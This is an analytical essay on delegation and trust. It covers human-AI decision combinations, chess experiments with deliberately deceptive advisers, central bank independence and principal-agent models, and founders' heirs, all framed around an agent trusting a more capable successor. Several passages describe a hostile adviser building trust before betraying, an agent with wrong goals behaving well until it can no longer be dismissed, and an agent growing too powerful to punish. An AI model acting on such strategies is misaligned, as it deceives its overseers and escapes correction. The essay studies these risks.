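People often see an AI system's answer and then decide for themselves. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone. It beat people alone by 0.46 in experiments where they were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better.

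They give an example in which researchers used the same set-up for different tasks, with an equally accurate program each time:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the program. A little algebra makes it clear how good they have to be. Suppose an adviser is right a fraction $a$ of the time. You spoil a fraction $s$ of its right answers by overruling them, and you correct a fraction $m$ of its mistakes. Your accuracy is then

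$$a - a\,s + (1-a)\,m$$

which is better than the adviser's own accuracy only if

$$\frac{m}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

To do at least as well as an adviser that is right 73% of the time, a person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct one of its mistakes as to spoil one of its right answers. For an adviser that is right 99% of the time, the ratio rises to 99. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the program's mistakes. With the hotel reviews, people spoiled more answers than they corrected and ended up four percentage points less accurate than the adviser.

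The better the adviser, the harder it is to improve on its advice by overruling it. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a few would be catastrophic, a veto that caught those could be worth keeping even if it lowered average accuracy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Across 420 papers, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combinations did 0.35 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the shortfall is probably not due to the particular studies in the first. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways.

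AI agents found and read the studies for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each stage and had a different AI model check more, but they warn that different models may make similar errors.

People's habits of trust are evidence that it is possible to judge well when to trust an adviser. The people who identified birds gained from a program less accurate than themselves and mostly knew when to overrule it. But these habits are a poor guide to how much trust is justified, because people also drop a better forecaster over errors smaller than their own. KataGo's users had the opposite problem. They had seen it make hardly any errors, so they had no reason to doubt its judgment about loops. An agent that copied human trust would have both weaknesses and would need another way to work out how much trust a successor deserves.

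### Advisers who want you to lose

None of the advisers in these experiments tried to mislead anyone. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed training chess programs to give deliberately misleading advice. They had in mind a future "oracle", an AI that could only exchange messages with people, whose users would not know whether it shared their goals.

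In one proposed experiment, a chess player gets either a friendly adviser that tries to help the player win or a hostile one that tries to make the player lose. Both advisers are far better at chess than the player and the opponent. The player knows how likely each kind is, and a hostile adviser is likely enough that following every suggestion would be worse than ignoring them all. The player, the opponent and both advisers would at first be programs that learn from huge numbers of games, and people could later take the player's place.

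The player would first choose a move and could then only keep it or switch to one the adviser suggested, so experimenters could measure whether the advice had any effect. They could also look for the probability that the adviser is friendly below which the player ignores all advice. Miller and colleagues would consider a threshold of 40% worse news for people dealing with a powerful oracle than one of 20%.

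Sometimes even an adviser that is probably hostile is worth following. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and the adviser knows which. If the adviser has a 20% chance of being friendly, you will win 20% of the time by following it and 10% of the time by guessing. Similarly, a chess player who is almost certain to lose risks little by taking advice. But bad advice could leave an agent with a safe default action much worse off.

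A hostile adviser could say anything a friendly adviser says to prove its good intentions. The friendly adviser's best moves may look bizarre to a weaker player, so it may have to suggest good moves that also look strong. The hostile adviser needs moves that look good but turn out badly several turns later. If it spends too long building trust with good advice, the player may reach a position that is easy to win without help.

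### Deception Chess

In 2023 Yudkowsky suggested an experiment in which a chess player would take advice from three stronger human players, two of whom were lying. He wanted to know whether people could get useful help with AI safety from AI systems they could not trust. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports the first such game organized on the forum LessWrong, in which Zane was the honest adviser.

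Zane estimated the rating of the player, Alex, at very roughly 850, the advisers' at about 1550, and that of the opponent, a chess program, at about 1250. By the Elo formula, Alex could expect to score about 9% against the program when playing alone, and an adviser could expect about 85%. All four people talked in the same online chat for two and a half hours. Alex knew that two of the advisers were lying but not which two.

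Alex won. He then put a 70% probability on aphyer being the honest adviser, but aphyer was one of the liars.

Alex had concentrated on judging moves instead of advisers. He avoided positions that looked risky, and he treated a move that all three advisers recommended as a strong signal. This rule makes sense when exactly one adviser is honest, because a move they all recommend must have the honest adviser's support. Agreement between two of them is much weaker evidence, since they may be the two liars.

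An adviser's honesty did not always predict whether the advice was right. At move 21, Zane, who was honest, supported a queen move that might have lost the game. Aphyer, who was dishonest, also thought it was the best move, so he argued against it by inventing a worry that the queen would get trapped. Alex followed Aphyer's advice, and a chess engine later confirmed that the danger was real. At move 30, Alex turned down a sacrifice that Zane thought would win easily, because it looked like a trap. Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the opponent played so badly that Aphyer never got the chance.

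Before the games, people had pointed out that the player could expose a liar by making two advisers play out a disputed position against each other. Zane banned this because someone deciding whether to carry out an AI's plan in the real world couldn't test it elsewhere first.

In the second game, a beginner called Max lost with advisers rated about 1900. They could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser struggled to make a better case than the liars. Short of time, Max followed the advice of a liar called Blake and captured a rook, leaving his own queen to be taken, while the honest adviser insisted the capture was a horrible blunder. Max said afterwards that he was sure Blake was lying. He hadn't realized there were two liars, but when he learned this, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence.

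Max had also misunderstood some chess notation, and people disagreed about whether this spoiled the game as a test. One reader thought such mistakes belonged in the test, because people who depend on far more capable advisers will often be confused, and a good adviser has to allow for that.

One win in two games is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true chance of winning between about 1% and 99%. Zane never organized more than two games, and nobody played matching games without advisers for comparison. Distinguishing a 50% chance of winning from a 70% chance would take roughly 90 games with advisers and 90 without.

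Alex won despite being wrong about who was honest, while Max was right and still lost. Alex's mistake didn't lose him the game because he chose every move himself and found it much easier to recognize a good move than to think of one. Someone who endorses a successor no longer makes the decisions, so they have to judge correctly whether the successor is honest.

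## Central banks and other bodies trusted to decide

Governments also hand over decisions they cannot predict, on a much larger scale. In most rich countries, elected politicians leave interest rates to a central bank, whose officials can raise the cost of borrowing for millions of people without a minister's approval. Higher rates discourage spending and so hold prices down, but this usually takes a year or more. The officials therefore make many more decisions before anyone can tell whether an earlier one was right.

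### What Britain handed over in 1997

Until May 1997, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates after monthly meetings with the governor of the Bank of England. Gordon Brown gave up this power within a week of becoming Chancellor. According to The Independent, he said he did so because more and more people thought short-term politics dominated the decisions.

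Brown mainly wanted interest rates set by people with different incentives, rather than by cleverer people. The Treasury already had capable economists. But a Chancellor facing an election gains from low rates, which make people better off for a while and push up prices later. Officials who never face the voters have less reason to cut rates for short-term gain.

Brown gave the Bank what economists call instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to reach a goal that someone else has set. As Rodgers (1998) explains in *The Bank of England Act*, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank decides how to meet it. The target was 2.5% at first and has been 2%, on a different price index, since 2003. A nine-member Monetary Policy Committee votes on the interest rate.

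The government knows what the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee is aiming for but not what it will do. On October 28, 2026, Chancellor Healey reconfirmed the 2% inflation target (Financial News, *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC*, 2026). A week later, the committee raised its interest rate for the first time since 2023. Eight of the nine members voted for the increase, up from three in the earlier vote, and the ninth wanted a bigger one (Popowicz, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*, 2026).

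This resembles watching a strong chess program play, except that the chess spectator can be confident of the result. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) put inflation at 3.5% in September and forecast about 5% by the middle of 2027, mostly because war in the Middle East had raised energy prices. A competent committee with the right goal can still miss it by a long way, so a bad result is only weak evidence against the committee.

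### Keeping the Bank to its goal

British law gives the government several ways to watch and influence the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. The committee must publish its minutes and every member's vote. A Treasury observer can speak at meetings but not vote, and MPs question the members in public. The Bank of England Act 1998 also lets the Chancellor appoint four of the nine members, so a government can gradually change the committee's outlook without interfering in any single decision.

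*Remit for the Monetary Policy Committee* (Reeves, 2024) requires the governor of the Bank of England to write an open letter to the Chancellor when inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target. The letter must explain why inflation has missed the target, what the committee is doing about it, how long that should take, and how the committee has weighed inflation against swings in output. If inflation is still that far off three months later, the governor must write again.

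Bailey (2026), the governor, wrote one of these letters in April 2026, when inflation had reached 3.3%. Before the war, the Bank had expected it to fall to about 2% that month. He pointed to the price of petrol, which had risen from 130 to 157 pence per liter, but acknowledged that services prices were still rising too fast. A Chancellor can easily check the price of petrol, but it is much harder to check whether a better committee would have brought services inflation down sooner. Most of the people who could judge this are central bankers or trained with them.

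Finally, the government can take the decision back. The Act's *Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) lets the Treasury give the Bank orders about monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government has used this power.

In December 2026 the Bank of England told MPs that the core principles of these arrangements should stay, but described the annual instructions and the open letters as unusual, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026).

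### What independence achieved

Investors reacted to Brown's announcement within hours. The British government sells ordinary bonds and also bonds whose payments rise with the retail price index, and the gap between their yields indicates how much inflation investors expect. Spiegel (1997), in *British Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, used this gap to estimate expected inflation before and after the announcement:

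| Bonds maturing in | Expected yearly inflation, May 2 | May 6 | Fall over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.60% | 3.45% | 0.39 points |
| 2006 | 3.80% | 3.57% | 0.55 points |
| 2016 | 3.85% | 3.51% | 0.60 points |

The one-day fall for the longest bonds was about ten times the typical movement over the previous 120 days. Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point that day, but investors had expected at least that much, and a small increase would hardly change their forecasts of inflation over the next 19 years. The two-week figures are harder to interpret because the period includes the general election of May 1.

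Spiegel's fuller paper, *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, treats the estimates as a minimum because some investors already thought independence was likely. But these figures measure only what investors predicted. Retail prices actually rose by a little under 3% a year up to 2016, less than even the optimists of May 1997 had expected.

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Alex Cukierman found in 1992 that countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation. Adam Posen objected in 1995 that opposition to inflation, especially from banks and investors, might cause both. The comparisons also rely heavily on central banks' legal status, which doesn't capture informal pressure or the personalities of the people in charge. The British announcement is evidence against Posen's explanation, because the public's dislike of inflation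 can't have changed much in a day, but it is only one case.

Inflation averaged 2% over the Bank of England's first 25 years of independence, matching its current target (Economics Observatory, 2022). But by that anniversary in May 2022, inflation was already rising fast, and it reached 11.1% that October. In November 2021, the Bank had expected inflation to peak at about 5% in April 2022, but the actual figure that month was 9%. The Bank kept its interest rate at 0.1% until December 2021, then raised it in steps to 5.25% by August 2023. Inflation was back at 2% in May 2024.

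Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices in 2022, and no interest rate could have prevented that. Critics reply that inflation was already well above the target before the invasion and that the Bank should have acted sooner. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024. He found serious weaknesses in its models and software, but other central banks' forecasts had deteriorated about as much. This partly excuses the Bank, but it also suggests that central banks share methods and assumptions. If they do, their agreement in 2021 that inflation would soon pass was weaker evidence than it seemed.

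No Chancellor took back control of interest rates during those years, although people were angry about prices. A government that had done so would have had to set rates using the same forecasts, with an election approaching.

### Why partly shared goals can be enough

Economists have a simple model of when to delegate. The right decision is a number $\theta$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the decision made is $y$, the government suffers a loss of $(y-\theta)^2$. Its central bank knows $\theta$ and the government does not, but the bank prefers the decision $\theta + b$, where $b$ is the difference between their goals. If $b$ were 0, the bank would be like a medical specialist who shares all the patient's values. Suppose $b = 0.05$ and the scale from 0 to 1 represents interest rates from 0% to 10%. The bank then always wants rates half a percentage point higher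 than the government would want if it knew $\theta$.

A government acting alone can do no better than to choose the middle of the scale, and its average loss is

$$\int_0^1 \left(\tfrac12 - \theta\right)^2 d\theta = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

If it lets the bank decide, the decision is always 0.05 too high, so the loss is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$.

The government might prefer to ask the bank for advice and keep the decision. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the adviser has slightly different goals. A bank that expected the government to believe its exact figure would always add 0.05 to it. The government knows this and would not believe exact figures, so the bank can only be believed when it speaks roughly. With $b = 0.05$, the most informative advice possible has just three levels:

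| Bank's advice | True value of $\theta$ | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The bank has no reason to lie about these ranges. When $\theta$ is 0.133, it would like a decision of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.300. It prefers the lower decision when $\theta$ is below 0.133 and the higher one when $\theta$ is above it. To keep the bank honest, each range has to be $4b = 0.2$ wider than the one below. A fourth range won't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would take up $0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2$ on a scale of length 1.

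When the advice has $N$ levels, the government's average loss is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}$$

With three levels this comes to about 0.016, far less than the loss from acting alone but more than six times the loss from letting the bank decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that delegation is better than advice unless the difference in goals is large relative to what the government doesn't know. In this example, delegation is better than any informative advice, because such advice has at least two levels, which makes the last term of the formula alone at least $b^2$, the whole loss from delegating.

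| Difference in goals, $b$ | Acting alone | Best advice | Letting the bank decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

Delegation beats acting alone when $b^2 < \tfrac{1}{12}$, that is, when $b$ is below about 0.29. A government that knew only that the right interest rate lay somewhere between 0% and 10% should therefore accept a bank that always set it 2.8 points too high, rather than set the rate itself. Delegation can be worthwhile even when goals are only partly shared, and the less the trustor knows, the less the goals need to overlap.

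That result depends on the model's assumptions about the two sides' goals and the decisions open to them, though it sounds encouraging for an agent with a much smarter successor because the agent knows so much less.

### When the difference in goals is unknown

The government in the model knows that $b$ is 0.05, but a real government has to estimate it. If the bank's favorite decision were 10 units away from the right one instead of 0.05, the loss would be 100. Delegation normally reduces the government's loss by about 0.081 compared with acting alone, so delegating is no longer worthwhile if the chance of such a bank is above roughly one in 1,200.

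Limiting what the bank may do lets the government tolerate far more doubt about the bank's goals, because it knows the worst thing the bank can do. If the government accepts only decisions between 0 and 1, the worst bank of this kind will always choose 1, and the average loss falls from 100 to one third. The government should then delegate as long as the chance of getting such a bank is below about 24%.

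Central banks come fairly close to meeting this condition, since most of their decisions concern one interest rate, but the list of possible actions has grown. When rates were near zero in 2009, the Bank of England began buying huge quantities of bonds, which few people had in mind in 1997. Reeves's instructions allow the committee to use unconventional tools, but require it to work with the government on the arrangements if a tool affects particular markets and involves credit risk. Someone therefore has to notice that an action is new. A much more capable agent may find actions that nobody considered when drawing up the list, and limits on its choices help only if they cover those actions too.

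The model also keeps $b$ the same however much the agent knows. This is reasonable for a central bank, since a better forecast doesn't change what the governor wants. It is a less safe assumption for an agent that rewrites itself, or for one whose new abilities let it pursue aims it couldn't achieve before.

### Taking the power back

Being able to take back power limits the damage from a badly chosen agent. If a government in the model faced twenty decisions and could dismiss a bank with the wrong goals after the first, it could accept about twenty times the risk of appointing such a bank as it could if dismissal were impossible. This works only if the bank's first decision reveals its goals. A patient agent with the wrong goals would behave well until the government could no longer dismiss it.

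Making power too easy to reclaim also has a drawback. When the bank chooses 0.65, the government can work out that $\theta$ must be 0.60 and will want to change the decision to match. A bank that expects this will stop revealing what it knows through its choices. The government will then get only rough advice again, and its loss will be 0.016 instead of 0.0025. To gain from delegating, the government has to accept decisions that it knows are slightly wrong.

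British law deals with this by making the Treasury's power awkward to use. A Chancellor who only thought rates were half a point too high would have to claim extreme circumstances and then defend the claim in Parliament. But Spiegel pointed out that the wording is vague, so a government might use the power when it just disagreed with the Bank, which is when independence matters most.

In the United States, the president appoints the governors of the Federal Reserve, with the Senate's approval, for 14-year terms, and can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, Donald Trump tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook, citing allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. No president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Trump had been demanding lower interest rates, and Cook said the allegation was a pretext to punish her for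 refusing to give in (Marianas Variety, *Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook*).

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), government lawyers argued before the US Supreme Court that only the president could judge whether there was cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor. Five of the nine justices disagreed. They held that courts can review the president's reasons, and that a governor must hear the evidence and have a chance to answer it before being removed. They also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. They reasoned that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would know this and it would affect how they voted.

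This is the same difficulty as in the model. A president who can easily dismiss governors doesn't need to overrule them, because governors who want to keep their jobs will try to do what they think he wants. He would get the interest rate he would have chosen himself, and the country would lose most of the benefit of letting someone else decide.

The justices did not decide whether Trump may remove Cook. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that lower courts must still establish the facts. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) observes that presidents can still fire governors if they establish a cause more carefully. On the same day, the Court ruled in another case that presidents may fire the heads of other independent agencies at will. Fortune (2026) called the Federal Reserve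 "one important exception". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting in Cook's case, saw serious tension between the two rulings. The majority relied on the fact that the early United States had also kept its national banks at a distance from politicians.

In 1832, President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank of the United States, which he could not control. The justices blame his campaign against the bank in large part for the financial panics of the following decades. Congress did not try again to create a central bank for almost 80 years. The power to take back authority protects against a bad agent, but someone with poor judgment can also use it to destroy a useful one.

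All these arrangements depend on other people. A governor can rely on judges to stop a president, and a Chancellor can rely on civil servants and the police if the Bank refuses a lawful order. (Founders who hand over their property for good give up this kind of protection.)

### Choosing an agent who wants something different

In the delegation model, any difference in goals leaves the government worse off. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, described a case in which a difference helps.

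In a simple version of his argument, the government dislikes inflation but also wants output to be $k$ percentage points above its normal level, and it gives this goal a weight of $\lambda$ relative to low inflation. It can raise output for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. But people understand this temptation, so they come to expect inflation of $\lambda k$ and build it into wages and prices. With $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 2$, the country gets two percentage points of unwanted inflation every year, and output stays at its normal level. If the government appoints a central banker who gives output half as much weight, unwanted inflation falls to one point.

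A banker who cared only about inflation ($\lambda = 0$) would remove it entirely, but would let all of an unexpected shock, such as an oil shortage, fall on output. A banker who puts weight $\lambda$ on output lets a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of the shock fall on output, which is half at a weight of 1 and two thirds at a weight of one half. Rogoff concluded that the best central banker dislikes inflation more than the public does, but not infinitely more.

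Someone who knows their own weakness may therefore benefit from choosing a trustee who doesn't share it. An agent that knows it tends to put things off might want a more impatient successor. But Rogoff's government knows exactly what its weakness is and roughly how much its agent's goals should differ from its own. Someone who knows only that the trustee's goals are different has no reason to expect this benefit.

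### Paying for results

Governments could instead appoint anyone competent and reward them for low inflation. New Zealand moved towards this in 1989 with a law that let the government dismiss its central bank governor for missing the agreed inflation target, whereas a British governor who misses the target only has to write a letter.

When only some parts of a job can be measured, stronger rewards for those parts take effort away from the rest, because people's time and attention are limited. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, for example, the teachers will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity or clear speaking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed salary with no bonus can be the best contract, even if the school can measure some of the results perfectly.

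A governor who earned a bonus for every month of 2% inflation would have reason to get inflation back to target as fast as possible, even if doing so caused a recession that put hundreds of thousands of people out of work. Reeves has asked the committee to consider such effects, but has given no formula for weighing them. The government is relying on the members to use their judgment and to care about unemployment themselves. Rewards work best when someone can measure an agent's whole job, which would be hardest for a successor that took over everything its predecessor cared about.

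### Penalties for an agent that can escape them

Penalties have a further weakness when the trustee is more capable than whoever enforces them. Let $G$ be what an agent gains by misbehaving, $F$ the penalty and $q$ the chance that it actually suffers the penalty. An agent that cares only about its own gains and losses will behave only if

$$qF \ge G$$

A fine of £1,000 is enough to stop someone from stealing £100 if the chance of paying it is at least 10%. If the thief hides well enough to cut the chance to 1%, the fine has to be £10,000, and at one in a million it has to be £100 million. Nobody can collect a fine like that from an ordinary thief, so raising the penalty eventually stops working. A more capable agent can also usually gain more from misbehaving, which raises $G$.

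The chance $q$ also has two parts, the chance that the misconduct is discovered and the chance that someone is then able to impose the penalty. Better monitoring helps with discovery, but it does nothing about an agent that has become too powerful to punish.

Nicholas Biddle, who ran the Second Bank of the United States, tried to become that powerful. After Jackson began moving the government's money out of the bank in 1833, Biddle cut its lending sharply, hoping the resulting distress among businesses would force politicians to give in. He was using the power politicians had granted him to stop them from taking it away. The plan failed because the distress turned many people against the bank, and its federal charter ran out in 1836. Biddle controlled a large share of the country's credit, but he could not stop people from seeing what he was doing or from voting for his opponents.

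## Founders who hand over to heirs and trustees

A government that regrets giving its central bank control of interest rates can take that control back, but people who leave a fortune to their heirs can't, because they will be dead before the heirs make most of their decisions. They have to decide beforehand whom to trust and for how many generations.

### Buffett's children

Warren Buffett, who built up the investment company Berkshire Hathaway, is giving nearly all his wealth to charity. He and his first wife expected her to outlive him and distribute the money, but she died in 2004. In a letter to Berkshire's shareholders, Buffett (2024) recalled that their three children were not yet ready to handle so much. From 2006 he gave their foundations far more to spend and watched how they used it. After 18 years he wrote that he trusted all three completely and that they would distribute his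 shares after his death.

He added that "future generations are another matter," because nobody could foresee their priorities, intelligence or fidelity. But the children were by then 71, 69 and 66, and the money might outlast them, so he designated three somewhat younger people, whom the children knew well, to take over if necessary. He did not publish their names.

Buffett doesn't try to predict what his children will fund. In his next Thanksgiving letter, Buffett (2025) wrote that they could respond to new tax policies and other changes after his death, and that "ruling from the grave does not have a great record". Even if his children are no cleverer than he is, they will know things he can't know now, so they can do better than any instructions he might leave, as long as they want roughly what he wants.

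Buffett has good evidence about his children, but it comes from their work with smaller sums. By 2025 each child had gone from giving away very little to giving away more than $500 million a year. Buffett now plans to give all his remaining shares to the family's four foundations by the end of 2034. These shares were still worth more than $160 billion after his gift of November 2026, according to *Warren Buffett is giving $5.4 billion to his family foundations for Thanksgiving* (Lake, 2026). If the share price stays the same and each child's foundation keeps getting a fifth of the money, each of the three will receive about $4 billion a year, eight times as much as before.

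Buffett also requires the foundations' decisions to be unanimous. He explained that people will always ask his children for money, and that each child can now refuse by saying that a brother or sister would never agree. The rule should also catch some mistakes. If each of three trustees would independently approve 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, all three would approve 73% of the good ones and only 0.1% of the bad. Ten trustees would agree on just 35% of the good ones, and Buffett concedes that his rule would not work for nine or ten children. Siblings who grew up together probably share some blind spots, so they would all approve more than 0.1% of bad proposals.

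### A promise that Buffett could stop keeping

In 2006 Buffett wrote that he was "irrevocably committing" to give shares to the Gates Foundation throughout his life. The South China Morning Post's *Buffett cuts off donations to Bill Gates’ charity after Epstein revelations* (2026) reports that he had given it more than $47 billion by July 2026, when he stopped. By then, US government files had revealed more about Bill Gates's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Gates denies knowing about Epstein's crimes, and the authorities have not accused Gates of any crime. According to ABC News' *Warren Buffett says kindness 'compounds'* (2026), Buffett said his children's readiness had more to do with his decision to stop than Gates's ties to Epstein.

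Buffett could still change his mind because he had been giving the shares away year by year. If he had handed them all over in 2006, he could not have acted on anything he learned later about Gates or his own children.

Buffett is now giving up that freedom faster than he has to. His earlier plan was for his children to distribute his fortune within ten years of his death (Funk, 2026, *Buffett omits gift to Bill Gates' foundation*). But in 2025 he wrote that his children were in their prime and would not stay there, and that he wanted them to give away most of the money before the alternates had to replace them. Waiting would let him keep watching his children and correcting his plans, but it would also make it more likely that people he trusts less end up in charge.

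Loyal people can also lose their ability to do the job. Buffett admits that he and Charlie Munger, his business partner, failed several times to act when a chief executive developed dementia or another debilitating illness. A board can deal with this if its members notice and speak up, but someone planning for after their death has to rely on other people to do both.

### How the Ford family lost control of its foundation

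Edsel Ford, son of the carmaker Henry Ford, set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000. Its charter gave its aims as "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare" (Ford and Walker, *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended*). Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests made it the largest foundation in the world. Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, became its president. He appointed the committee that wrote its mission statement and helped recruit trustees from outside the family.

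Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board in December 1976. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* quotes his letter at length. In it he called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and complained that many people in philanthropy seemed to have forgotten this. He asked the trustees to think about what they owed to the economic system that had produced the money. According to Stars and Stripes (1977), he also objected that the foundation was still working on as many problems as it had years earlier, with half the income, and was probably trying to do too much. Yet he praised its "magnificent record of achievement".

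Many conservatives took Henry Ford II's resignation from the Ford Foundation as proof that foundations betray the people who create them. Fleishman (2018), in *Puncturing the Myth of Henry Ford II's Foundation Resignation*, answers that trustees cannot depart from a donor's intentions if the donor never stated any concrete ones. This is a fair defense of the trustees, but it should worry other founders. The charter's stated purpose, "the public welfare", covers almost any charitable project, so nobody could have used it to show that the foundation had changed direction.

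Fleishman argues that Ford mainly felt regret at losing control, and Ford's own words support this. In 1973 he said that the family had lost control "the minute we started to enlarge the Board". The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that monitors charities, quotes a recording from the 1980s in which he blamed himself for being young, inexperienced and stupid. But Ford sounds much unhappier on that recording than Fleishman's account suggests.

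### Trusting an heir's choice of heirs

Edsel Ford put his son on the foundation's board, and his son helped choose the next trustees. Edsel may have had excellent reasons to trust his son with the foundation, but he could not use them to judge the strangers his son would recruit after Edsel's death.

Suppose that a founder, A, trusts her daughter B to give money away well, and that B trusts C. This alone does not give A a reason to trust C, because B might be very good at choosing charities but poor at judging people. A's total trust in B would have to extend to B's estimates of how much good C would do with the money, by A's standards. Twenty years of well-chosen grants are only weak evidence that those estimates deserve such trust, because choosing a successor is a different task, which most people do once or twice in their lives. B will also pick whoever is best by B's own standards.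 If these differ from A's, B could judge C perfectly and still make a choice that A would regret.

When C in turn chooses D, A needs B to be good at recognizing people who are good at choosing successors. Each further generation adds another judgment that A has less evidence about, and small risks also add up over many handovers. Buffett had watched his children make grants for 18 years, but he still approved all three of the next trustees himself, and he wrote that he had never wanted a plan that extended beyond his children.

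A founder who has evidence about two handovers can approve two, and after that has nothing to go on. This limit is a little like that of the descending chain of formal systems $T_7, T_6, \dots$, which allows only seven handovers. The analogy fails on the point that matters most to a founder, because trust in the formal chain carries over from one system to the next. $T_7$ proves that whatever $T_6$ proves is true, and $T_6$ proves that whatever $T_5$ proves is true, so $T_7$ can trust $T_5$ without new evidence.

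Unlike successors in the formal chain, heirs don't have to be weaker reasoners than their parents. A granddaughter may be wiser than the founder and can earn the trust of the people around her through her own record, although the founder will never see that record.

### What outlasts the first heirs

Founders use several tools to keep their money going where they want it to go. Some of these stop working when the people they chose themselves have died:

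| Tool | What is left after the first heirs |
|---|---|
| Choosing people the founder knows | Nothing, since later trustees are strangers to the founder |
| Upbringing and shared culture | Whatever each generation manages to teach the next |
| A written purpose | The words, but later trustees decide what they mean |
| Courts that can revise the purpose | All of it, while the legal system lasts and someone brings a case |
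| Rules for choosing trustees | The procedure, but not the judgment of those who first used it |
| A time limit | All of it, until the money is gone |

Upbringing is probably the strongest of these tools for one generation. Buffett credits his children's values mainly to their mother, and nobody else will have been raised by her. Institutions try to pass on values to their staff in a similar way. Each year, the Gates Foundation gives its most important internal award to the person who best represents the values of Gates's father, its first leader. Such a custom can last a long time, but most of the people who keep it up will never have met the person it honors.

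The purpose written into a bequest can become obsolete. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left $10,000 for books, speeches and newspapers that would turn Americans against slavery. The United States abolished slavery before the courts had finished with his will. English and American judges can redirect such gifts to a similar purpose under a doctrine called *cy-près*, from the French for "as near as possible". In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts directed the money to the education of former slaves.

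Judges are much less willing to change a trust's purpose when it is still possible but no longer makes much sense. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million for charity in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. A takeover then raised their value to more than $250 million, and the foundation that managed them wanted to spend some of the money in poorer counties nearby. A California judge refused to allow this in 1986 because the money could still do good in Marin. Courts that rule this way hold trustees to the original purpose, even when another use of the money would do more good.

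A founder can set rules for how many trustees there will be and who appoints them, but whoever applies those rules in fifty years will use their own judgment. The Ford Foundation's board elects its own new members, so the trustees who took the foundation out of the family's control were following its rules.

A time limit on the foundation avoids this by removing the later handovers. John Olin, who made his fortune in chemicals and munitions, was alarmed when Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board. He reasoned that if people who did not share the founder's principles could take over while a Ford still sat on the board, they could certainly take over his foundation after his death. He told his trustees to spend all the money during their working lives, and the foundation made its last grants in 2005.

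In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would close on December 31, 2045. He wrote in *My new deadline* that too many urgent problems needed the money now, that the foundation could reach its goals sooner than he had planned, and that a fixed date would give its partners more certainty. He also did not want people to say that he had died rich. He did not mention any fear that later trustees would change course. The foundation's first charter had it closing several decades after he and his then wife, Melinda, died. He will be 90 when it closes under the new plan, so he may be able to oversee it to the end.

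Fleishman worries that if donors set time limits on their foundations and stop creating permanent ones, the United States will lose much of its capacity to start new charitable institutions. Time limits also suit only tasks that can be finished, such as giving away a founder's money, and not continuing ones such as governing a country.

### When a change of values is a betrayal

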